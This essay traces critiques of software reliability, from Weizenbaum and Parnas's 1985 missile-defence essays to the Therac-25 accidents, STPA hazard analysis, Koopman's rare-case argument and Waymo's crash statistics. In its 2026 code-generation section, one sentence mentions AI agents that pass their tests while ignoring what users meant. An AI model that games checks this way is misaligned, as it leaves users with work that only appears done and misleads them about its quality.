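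Benjamin Kuipers, a young AI researcher at MIT, thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against AI researchers. Weizenbaum's exchange with McCarthy supports this view, since they spent much of it on politics and on who had misquoted whom. Michie wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy".

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist who had helped to start the Dendral project, gave the best reply to the argument about incomprehensible programs. In a review for the New York Times, Lederberg (1976) agreed that Dendral's success depended on a strong theory. But he thought some problems were too complex for any program that people write out in detail, and that researchers should let programs grow beyond what their authors had planned. He considered such a program "another experiment, to be validated only by experience", and thought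 nobody should trust it just because its designers were clever.

This is a good objection to the idea that people can rely only on what they understand. A post office can check a program that reads handwritten addresses by comparing 100,000 of its readings with the right answers and counting the mistakes, without knowing how the program works. The method needs known right answers, plenty of cases, and a program that stays the same. Target selection often has no known right answer, because nobody may ever learn who was in the building. Nuclear war games have too few cases to check against, and test results soon go out of date for a patchwork program that someone alters every month. So Lederberg was right about programs in general, but his reply hardly applies to the ones Weizenbaum had named.

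Lederberg also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous. Weizenbaum had suggested that the main use of speech recognition would be spying on private conversations. Lederberg took that danger seriously, but pointed out that the same machines could spare millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. Dictation and captions are now everyday uses, so he was right to be cautious about deciding which inventions to avoid.

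### Rosenberg's thesis

Rosenberg's thesis, which Weizenbaum supervised, qualified his claim. She wrote that incomprehensibility depends on who is using a system and what for, and is not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation program may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but incomprehensible to the analysts who have to modify it. How much understanding people need also depends on what happens if the program fails, so a level of reliability that is fine for a university project may be unacceptable in air traffic control.

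A system can be incomprehensible even when its rules are clear. Rosenberg described a computer system that the Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers found that no complete set of rules for banking existed, because staff had settled unusual cases one at a time. The designers had to write the missing rules, which changed how the bank treated people. A programmer could have understood every line of the new program, but customers still could not see why the bank had stopped making exceptions.

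Her account also weakens Weizenbaum's division between theories and patchworks. She used Macsyma, the algebra program he had cited as Mathlab, as her model of a comprehensible system, because users can check its answers against mathematics. But she conceded that the code of such a system may be largely incomprehensible, and that a theory can reveal an error without showing how to fix it. A program can therefore be a patchwork inside and still give answers that people can dispute, although Weizenbaum had treated disputing an answer and understanding the code as nearly the same thing.

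Rosenberg then asked whether mathematical proof could cure the problem. The usual method was to attach a statement to each key point in a program and prove that it holds whenever the computer gets there. Take a loop that adds up n payments. It starts with a total T = 0 and a counter i = 0, and each time round it adds the next payment to T and 1 to i. The statement is:

T = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵢ

This is true at the start, when both sides are zero. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards, because both sides have grown by the same payment. When i reaches n, T is the sum of all the payments. A separate proof shows that the loop ends, since i goes up by 1 each time and must reach n.

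In 1980 the method worked only for fairly simple programs, and Rosenberg worried that a long automatic proof would be harder to follow than the program itself, so users would have to take the proof on trust too. This worry is much less serious now, because computers have checked far longer proofs and people can accept a proof without reading it if they trust the program that checks it.

Her other doubt, that no proof can show that a program's specification matches what people wanted, has held up better. If the bank meant to leave out payments that bounced, the total is wrong even though the proof above is valid. Rosenberg recommended using proofs together with testing, documentation and ordinary judgment, and she wanted people to decide how much to rely on a system before they began using it.

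It is unclear whether she carried these ideas into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigned on military computing in the 1980s. Weizenbaum opposed the American missile-defence programme in the same years, and one obituary called him a co-founder of the group. A comment at Grand Text Auto (2008) corrects the obituary, saying that he did not co-found the group but later received an award from it.

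### Neural networks

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), a work on making neural networks explainable, opens with a passage from a talk Weizenbaum gave in 1986. In it, he complains about researchers who say that computers "understand" and "decide", but he doesn't mention programs that nobody can follow. The quotation is a tribute, not evidence that the work's methods came from him.

Weizenbaum's explanation of how programs become opaque does not fit neural networks. Nobody ever understood the weights of a large network, so that understanding was not lost when staff left, and keeping the team together or writing better documentation would not provide it. The St Andrews lecture describes another way a program can be hard to follow, using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular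 move, because it examined far too many positions for a person to retrace.

The consequences Weizenbaum described can be tested separately from their cause. His point that organisations make decisions by rules nobody knows applies even more strongly to neural networks. But the case for accepting such rules is also stronger than it was in 1972. Patchwork programs were usually just the result of haste. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes a writer who argues that inscrutable models can sometimes predict far better than models people build by hand.

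Weizenbaum's claim that nobody can change such systems is mostly wrong. Engineers routinely retrain networks without first finding a faulty line of code, but they cannot easily tell what else the retraining has changed. If they retrain a car's automatic braking system to ignore shadows under bridges, it may also begin to ignore people in dark clothes. Each retraining also makes the old test results a little less useful, which is a problem for people like Lederberg who want to rely on experience.

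Weizenbaum's claim about responsibility was weak from the start. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite without knowing what the dog was thinking, and a court can treat a bank or an army that chooses to use a program the same way. But when nobody understands a program, nobody can give the reasons for its decisions. That still matters to someone whom a bank has refused a loan, because nobody can correct a mistaken reason without knowing what it was.

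Whether people can dispute a program's answer depends less on the program than Weizenbaum thought. If a neural network gave x sin x − cos x as the integral of x cos x, a student could prove it wrong by differentiating, as with Mathlab, because the theory needed to check the answer comes from mathematics rather than the program. Chemists can likewise test a network's proposed structure against new measurements. But someone who doubts a network's choice of bombing target has no such check, like Weizenbaum's officer in 1972.

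## David Parnas on missile-defence software and AI, 1985

David Parnas had close knowledge of the kind of military programs that Weizenbaum condemned without giving much detail. By 1985 he had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and he was advising the Pentagon on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative. This was President Reagan's March 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, which critics called "Star Wars". Parnas came to believe that nobody could ever know whether the software would work, and that AI would be little help.

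### The resignation

The Pentagon office that ran the plan had asked a panel of computer scientists which problems they would have to solve before anyone could deploy a missile defence. Parnas resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. He gave up a consulting post that paid $1,000 a day, according to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002). *American Scientist* published the essays, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted them in December for its forum on computer risks. In the reprint, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had never objected to defence work and that his doubts were only about this project.

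Some of Parnas's evidence came from his own struggles. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to write a second version of one of their programs using the careful methods that academics recommended, so that they could compare the results. They expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Parnas concluded that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them and worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything similar to a missile shield. He wrote that he could not build one even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that.

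He also complained that every panel member stood to profit if the project continued. That may well have been true, but it is irrelevant to whether the software would work.

### Counting states

Parnas began by asking why software fails more often than other engineering products. If a bridge sags by one centimetre under a 10-tonne lorry and by two under a 20-tonne lorry, an engineer can be confident that a 15-tonne lorry will not bring it down. A small change in the load makes a small change in the sag, so a few tests show how the bridge will behave under many different loads.

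A program can work under one load and fail under a slightly larger one. Suppose a tracking program stores the number of objects in the sky as 16 binary digits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. The program works with 100 objects and with 65,000, but at 65,536 the count goes back to zero and the screen shows an empty sky. Bowyer describes the attack that planners had in mind as tens of thousands of warheads among hundreds of thousands of decoys, so a fault like this could easily stay hidden in tests and appear in the war.

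Since the cases in between prove so little, a tester would like to try every case. Parnas gave no figures for this, but they are easy to supply. A program with ten yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and a computer can run through them in an instant. With 100 such variables, the number of states is:

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

Testing every combination of 100 two-valued variables at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. And 100 such variables is very few, since four ordinary whole numbers in a computer's memory take up 128 binary digits.

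Computer chips have enormous numbers of states too. But Parnas pointed out that a chip consists largely of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Programmers rarely have a reason to write the same code thousands of times. They can divide a program into modules, which greatly reduces the testing needed if the modules don't affect each other. Ten separate modules with ten two-valued variables each need only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 tests. If every module can affect every other, the tester has to multiply the modules' states instead of adding them, which again gives 1.27 × 10³⁰ tests.

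The number of states alone does not make a large program useless, since banks and telephone companies also rely on programs with more states than anyone could test. Parnas's explanation was that programming is "a trial and error craft". People release a program when they are no longer finding errors very quickly, and its users find more of them. Because no one can test all their states, large programs need a long period of real use before anyone should trust them, and a missile shield could not have one.

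### A program for one battle

The software would have had to work the first time, because nobody could stage a nuclear war to test it or repair it during one. Parnas recalled that programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to correct faulty software, and that their notes were still on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A Soviet attack would leave no time for such repairs, since a missile would burn its engines for a few minutes and its warheads would then coast through space for less than half an hour.

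The enemy would also try to make the software fail. Programmers need to know how a target moves and what it looks like to a sensor, but the Soviet Union could keep these facts secret or change them on the day of an attack. It could also destroy some of the system's satellites and computers. Parnas had seen programs keep working after losing some of their parts only when engineers could predict the likely failures, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. He thought the missile shield would meet none of these conditions.

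Defenders of the plan pointed to the space shuttle, which also ran on large, complex programs. Parnas replied that NASA could delay a launch up to the last second, but the president could not call the Soviet Union and ask it to delay a war.

Parnas was not always careful about how much he claimed. In his introduction, he wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". Bowyer, in *Video Review*, quotes him as saying at a public debate that it was "absolutely impossible" to know beforehand whether the shield would work. The essays support only the second claim. An untested shield might have worked, but nobody could have counted on it.

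### Problems and rules of thumb

Some people hoped that AI would succeed where ordinary programming could not. Parnas answered that they were using "AI" to mean two different things. He used "AI-1" for any attempt to make computers solve problems that previously needed human intelligence, and "AI-2" for a technique in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and put them into a program.

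His example of AI-1 without AI-2 was a program that recognises speech by Bayesian mathematics. Such a program weighs how well each word fits the sound against how common the word is in that position:

P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word)

"Ate" and "eight" fit the same sound equally well. But if "eight" follows the words "six, seven" 500 times as often as "ate" does, the program will choose "eight".

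An AI-2 program might instead contain the rule "after a number, write 'eight'". The rule works until someone says, "Of the ten guests, seven ate early." The programmer then adds an exception for guests, and later another for horses. Parnas objected that rules from experts are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that adding one whenever the old ones fail makes a program hard to understand or predict. "One never knows when the program will fail", he wrote. These programs resemble Weizenbaum's patchworks, except that their programmers regarded patching as a proper method.

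The Bayesian program might also get the guests wrong. But it follows from a stated theory, so its designers can estimate how often that will happen and see which probability to improve.

Parnas said he had seen outstanding work in AI-1. The best of it used ordinary scientific methods and did not try to copy how people say they solve problems. But he could find no techniques in it that were unique to AI, and most of it applied only to the specific problem being solved, so he saw nothing there that would make missile defence feasible.

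Parnas put statistical speech programs in the category whose best work he admired. These programs take their probabilities from recordings, which is a form of learning from data, so his essay was not an early attack on machine learning. Neural networks don't fit neatly into either of his categories. They use mathematics instead of experts' rules, but their builders often cannot tell when they will fail, which was his complaint about AI-2. He wrote about AI again in 2017.

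His evidence against AI-2 came mostly from his own experience. He had looked closely at the claims of a few researchers and had always been disappointed, because their rules handled some obvious cases and left the rest to "future researchers". Everyone who praised such programs cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers. Parnas had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain, but he gave no source. His best argument was specific to missile defence. A rule-based program copies human experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there might be no experts to copy.

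### The case for a decentralised defence

The panel finished its work without Parnas and published it in December as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The members agreed with him on much. They wrote that all useful programs of any complexity contain errors, that no breakthrough would produce ten million lines of error-free code, and that nobody could test a full shield short of war. They did not expect AI, automatic programming or mathematical proof to be enough. But they concluded that technology of the next several years could produce the software if engineers designed the weapons to suit it. Contractors had instead been choosing the sensors and weapons first and treating the computing as something they could add for less than 5% of the cost.

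The panel wanted small groups of satellites that would pick their own targets. Without central control, two satellites would sometimes fire at the same missile, and preliminary simulations suggested that the shield would need about 20% more shots as a result, or 1,200 instead of 1,000. But the software would be simpler, and engineers could test one group and infer how the whole shield would perform. The members noted that nobody had ever tested America's nuclear force all at once either. If 16 out of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners assume that about 80% will do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

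This is a good answer to the problem of counting states, because testers can add the states of separate groups instead of multiplying them. But it works only if the groups fail independently. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with a 90% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that fewer than 80 will work is below one in a thousand. If they all rely on the same assumption about Soviet decoys, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that every group fails. On average, 90 groups work in both cases. Testers cannot tell which case applies by using American copies of Soviet decoys.

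The Eastport Study Group suggested that different companies write different software for the groups, so that they would be unlikely to share a mistake. It also wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same errors. They probably would if the errors came from bad intelligence about the enemy. The panel admitted that some coordination was still needed, for instance to stop too many warheads from reaching one area, and that engineers could test that part only by simulation. Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a press report. The panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, and Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, vigorously disputed his arguments.

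The two sides also met that autumn in a debate at MIT organised by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Weizenbaum spoke alongside Parnas, while Cohen and Charles Seitz, a computer scientist from the California Institute of Technology, defended the panel. Some of the audience laughed when the moderator said that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, because it is very hard to keep identical records on many computers scattered through space. Seitz argued that engineers already understood chains of command well, and that a hierarchy matched the physical layout of the satellites and divided the software naturally into modules.

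Bowyer, who turned the debate into a course for students, judges that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz never refuted him. Bowyer's summary, which he admits is simplified, has Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". The summary is a little unfair to Seitz's side, because the panel's report discusses testing at length, but it is fair about unknown decoys, a problem that a hierarchy does not solve.

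Bowyer also notes that Parnas and Seitz relied on different parts of Reagan's speech. Parnas took the call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Seitz took the milder promise of research that would begin to remove the threat. The panel's own aim was a shield good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed. The shield could serve that purpose without anyone knowing that it worked, because Moscow would share Washington's uncertainty about the software. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, made this argument in 2001, when he said that even a faulty system would make an adversary think twice. Parnas's very strong case against relying on the shield in place of other protection was much weaker against building it to add to the enemy's doubts, although he did argue at MIT that it would leave the United States worse off.

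James Ionson, of the Pentagon office, said that the software did not have to be free of errors as long as it could tolerate them, and that if this took another million lines of code, "then so be it". Extra code can catch faults that its programmers expect, but it also introduces new ones and does not help against a decoy that nobody thought of.

### The effect on policy

Others had raised the problem before Parnas. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular publication to explain it. An earlier official study, led by James Fletcher, had warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software afterwards. Cimbala (2014), in a review of Rebecca Slayton's history of the missile-defence debates, *Arguments That Count*, quotes her finding that software was "the dominant computing challenge"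 from the Defense Department's first studies of the plan onward.

The resignation drew attention to the software arguments. Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, another review of Slayton's book, says that the Reagan administration began to notice them only after Parnas resigned. They also reached the front page of the New York Times, according to Kanakia, in *Who Speaks for Science?*, a report of a talk by Slayton. The Ronald Reagan Library's file list *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* includes Parnas's letter and essays among the papers of Jack Matlock, who worked for the National Security Council. The essays therefore reached the White House staff within three months, but their presence in the file doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind.

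Slayton also explains why people listened in 1985. Computer specialists had made much the same objection to missile defence in the late 1960s, but its supporters had easily dismissed them as pessimists. By the 1980s the specialists had mathematical models to cite, more standing as scientists, and seats on Pentagon panels, which is partly why Parnas's resignation from one made news. His argument was also harder to settle than an argument in physics. Slayton uses "arbitrary complexity" to describe how institutions and their changing expectations keep altering what software has to do, whereas the laws of motion stay the same.

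Congress then ordered a study of the plan, including the feasibility of its software, in a spending law for fiscal year 1986. Its advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, published the study as *SDI* in 1988. The office found a "significant probability" that the shield would suffer a catastrophic failure, defined as a loss of at least 90% of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. It noted that the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. Pentagon officials replied that the problems were manageable, and that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system had entered service without complete tests.

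The Office of Technology Assessment's finding is close to Parnas's argument, and he had a documented link to the study as a member of its advisory panel. But Seitz was also on the panel, and the office warned that membership did not imply endorsement. Other specialists had reached similar conclusions in the meantime. In *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, Lin (1985) wrote in *Scientific American* that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. The press then overstated the office's finding. The office had called the probability of failure large enough to take seriously, but the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* described failure as "likely".

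Nobody built the shield that Reagan described. In 2004 the United States began to deploy a much smaller one, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Cimbala calls its test results mixed. Rumsfeld had said in 2001 that some parts would probably go into service before their tests were complete. Officials had accepted that the software was difficult, but they did not accept that they should do without a defence they could not test.

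### Code generation and proof in 2026

Two of the essays deal with shortcuts that people were already proposing in 1985, and both shortcuts have since improved enormously.

In automatic programming, a person writes a specification and the computer writes the program. Parnas traced the idea to the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape and "automatic programming" meant getting a machine to punch the holes. He argued that the phrase had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than those already in use, and that anything substantially different was unlikely to become practical for systems like the missile shield.

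This has failed as a forecast about programming in general. People now describe what they want in ordinary English, and AI agents write the code. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, although about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Older programming languages have fixed rules of translation, but an English request leaves many decisions open, so English is not simply the highest programming language so far, as a defender of Parnas might argue. For example, "Track every object" does not settle what to do when two objects cross on the radar. The AI has to choose, and the person who made the request may never learn that it did. Agents that pass their tests while ignoring what their users meant illustrate Parnas's warning that people make mistakes in specifications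 just as they do in programs.

The other shortcut was formal verification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. He distrusted long proofs that nobody but the author reads, with good reason at the time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The comparison with 500 lines is loose, because Parnas was counting lines of the program, not the proof. Still, his worry about long proofs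 has faded for the same reason as Rosenberg's.

In *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Halpern (2005) argued against Parnas that the number of bugs in software depends on how much is spent on removing them. Halpern guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost about $2,000 instead of $200, and that buyers prefer the cheaper version with bugs. A government defending its cities could afford nearly perfect software. AI has since made tests and proofs cheaper, which strengthens this argument.

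But the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence whose meaning mathematicians have agreed on since the 19th century, and nobody can write such a sentence for a missile shield. Engineers might expect balloon decoys to cool faster in space than heavy warheads, and specify that the program must ignore anything that cools quickly. A computer could check a proof that the program does exactly this. If an enemy hid each warhead inside a balloon, the program would ignore them all, even if it had no bugs.

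A similar problem arose when Nira Schwartz, an engineer, accused the defence company TRW of exaggerating how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. One Pentagon investigator strongly agreed with her. Bowyer reports that a team investigating the charges found the programs well designed, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Halpern avoids this difficulty by assuming that countries like North Korea would not have good decoys for some years.

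Parnas's point about missing specifications still holds, but it applies to fewer programs than it did in 1985. He wrote that people often cannot decide what they want from a system until they have played with it. The Eastport Study Group therefore proposed building several trial versions to discover the specification. In 1985, each version would have taken at least about 25 person-years. With AI to write the code, a hospital that is unsure what it needs from a booking system can try ten versions and keep the one its staff like. Trial versions of a missile shield also take less work now, and AI could invent thousands of attacks to test them. But the programmers do not know which decoys the enemy will use, and the enemy can change its plans on the day of the battle.

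## Safety engineers: Neumann, Leveson and Koopman

Peter Neumann, Nancy Leveson and Philip Koopman based their work mostly on machines that had already hurt people or would soon be on the road, whereas Parnas had argued about a missile shield that nobody had built. They assumed that software contains mistakes and asked what else would keep a mistake from injuring someone. They began to address machine-learned programs late, mainly through self-driving cars.

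### The Risks Forum

Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, started an online digest of computer failures on 1 August 1985, according to Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)* (2026). The digest was a compromise within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Some of its leaders wanted the society to condemn Reagan's missile defence plan as too risky, but others disagreed, so its president asked Neumann to create a public forum on the risks of computers in general.

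Readers sent reports to Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, and he edited them. The second issue (1985) lists items on an air traffic control problem, the Mariner 1 spacecraft and risks in AI. Neumann was still the moderator when issue 91 of volume 34 came out in April 2026. He died on 16 May, and a notice on the RISKS Forum (2026) says that friends and fellow researchers are looking for a way to carry on.

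An archive like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody writes in about a program that worked. One story is enough to refute a maker who says the failure cannot happen. But if the archive held 20 stories about hospital software and two about railway signals, hospital software might be worse, or there might just be more of it. Such stories could still have helped hospitals with a new radiation machine in 1985, because each knew only about its own accident.

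### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The strong beam was dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong position.

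In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. By then the program had begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It checked for corrections only at the start, so it missed hers. A separate part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable, so the screen showed electron mode and the turntable was set for electrons, but the beam was still set for X-rays.

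The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose far below the true one, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue. She could not see or hear the patient, because someone had unplugged the video link and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months later.

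AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the clinic put the machine back into use. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they found that the fault appeared only when someone typed the correction quickly.

The Therac-20, an older model, had the same bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, students who typed in unusual ways blew its fuses as often as three times a week, but the bug hurt nobody because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL left out much of this protection when it designed the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

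AECL's conduct made things worse. One person had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, but it left out programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a switch, although its engineers had found nothing wrong with it. After modifying the switch mechanism, AECL announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. It later told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries, even though it knew about Hamilton.

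After the Tyler accidents, AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the key that operators used for corrections and to tape its switch open. This dealt with one bug, but in January 1987 a different bug caused another patient in Yakima to receive thousands of rads. An AECL manager said that changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident too, but nobody had installed them yet.

Leveson and Turner could not interview the programmer or see how AECL managed the work, so they had to infer much of what they say about the company. Their case for separate safety circuits does not depend on those inferences, since the Therac-20 had such circuits and hurt nobody despite having the same bug. "There will always be another bug", they wrote. Anyone who blames an accident on a software error alone has to demand perfect software or no software, and Leveson and Turner considered both conclusions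 too pessimistic. Parnas, by contrast, had seen no way to make the missile shield trustworthy.

### Losses, hazards and commands

Leveson, who later moved to MIT, turned this view of accidents into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*. Engineers use it to look for ways people and machines could lose control of a dangerous process, even if no part breaks. The four steps in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) are easy to apply to a neural network that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

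The engineer first identifies the losses to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as a car being too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The detector passes labels to a planning program, which commands the brakes. Higher in the structure, engineers retrain the detector, and managers decide when to release it. The managers receive test scores, crash reports and customer complaints.

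The engineer then asks how each command could be unsafe. A "brake" command is unsafe if it doesn't come when a person is ahead, or if it comes when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. It is also unsafe if it comes too late or ends before the car has stopped.

The last step is to find out what could cause each unsafe command. Often the controller's model of the world is wrong. Thomas's later *STPA Introduction* (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs shook as they unfolded. The computer registered the vibration as a touchdown and shut off the engines, 40 metres above the surface according to slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers.

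Something similar could happen to the car. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), can slow by 7.5 metres per second each second, and first detects a woman standing with a bicycle 30 metres ahead. The detector labels her ten times a second. To avoid braking for shadows, the planner brakes only after receiving the same label five times in a row. If the label is "pedestrian" every time, the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres while the planner waits and 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres while braking. It stops 7.5 metres short of her.

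But if the detector produces "bicycle" four times, "pedestrian" four times, and then "bicycle" five times, the planner waits 1.3 seconds. The car then needs 19.5 + 15 = 34.5 metres to stop, and it hits her at about 30 km/h.

The network's label kept changing, but every label was defensible, and the planner worked as its programmers intended. An engineer who found this scenario would add a requirement that the car brake for anything solid in its path, whatever the label. The engineer would then ask why the company had missed the problem, and might find that it had tested the detector only on single images. Neither step would require knowing why the label kept changing.

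A machine can also be unreliable but safe, like the Therac-20 with its blown fuses. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, lists "confusing reliability with safety" among the mistakes engineers were still making 30 years later. She writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and that the Therac-25's coding errors were a rare exception. So she wants engineers to spend less effort showing that software meets its requirements and more on finding the right ones.

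Leveson distrusts estimates of probability even more. She says that in every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, someone had used such an estimate to convince managers that the accident could not happen. But her sample is biased, because nobody writes an accident report when an estimate turns out to be right. She also cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bars such predictions and had not lost a submarine since it began in 1963. Before that, the Navy had lost about one every three years. The programme has other strict rules, so the ban on predictions may not explain the improvement.

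### 275 million miles

STPA can show what a detector must never do, but not how often it will do it. Engineers have to find that out by testing, and there is a limit to what a clean record can prove. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that fits a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

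(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. (For Parnas's missile shield, n would have been zero.)

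The calculation assumes that the miles are comparable and the car stays the same, so strictly speaking, a company that retrains its detector has to start counting miles again.

### Koopman and the rare cases

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was closer to AI than Neumann or Leveson. In the Embedded interview *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, he says he has worked on computers built into other machines since about 1980 and on self-driving cars since the mid-1990s.

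Conventional car-safety standards expect engineers to write down what each part must do and to link every requirement to part of the design and a test. Koopman argued that this approach fails for perception systems that learn from training images instead of following written requirements. Those images may not include a child in a dinosaur costume, for example.

He also argued that driving more miles may not fill the gaps, because there can be an enormous number of rare cases. Suppose a car meets something its detector can't handle once every 100,000 miles. If there are ten kinds of surprise, each turns up once in a million miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will almost certainly meet them all, and engineers can fix them. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up once in 10 billion miles. The same fleet will meet only about 100 of them, and fixing those removes 0.1% of the problem.

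Koopman's answer was to make developers argue in writing that their vehicles were safe. GBH's *Philip Koopman* credits him with originating UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles published in April 2020. The safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories produced it with Edge Case Research, a company Koopman had co-founded. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) notes that the standard requires an assurance case for the vehicle's whole life. In the costume example, a developer might claim that the car will not hit the child, argue that a laser sensor makes it stop for any solid object, and offer track test results as evidence.

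UL 4600 gives developers long lists of things to consider, so that they are less likely to overlook something awkward, but it does not tell them how to design a car. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that whoever writes the assurance case also decides what "safe" means. They propose requiring a vehicle to satisfy several constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. Under this rule, a fleet that halved road deaths but drove past stopped school buses could still fail. Koopman made the same case for constraints in June 2026, according to the programme of the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026).

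### Waymo's record

Developers reply that they can learn a lot without waiting for deaths. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Kalra and Paddock's similar figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record without a death. Waymo does not claim to have passed the test, and says it has not yet driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths.

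Waymo therefore counts crashes that happen more often. Human drivers in the areas where it operates have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so by the 3/n rule about 14 million miles without one would show a lower rate. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. The count of 3 could be low by chance, but even if the true average were nearly 9, the top of the 95% confidence interval, the reduction would still be about 85%. Crashes with any injury were down by 82%.

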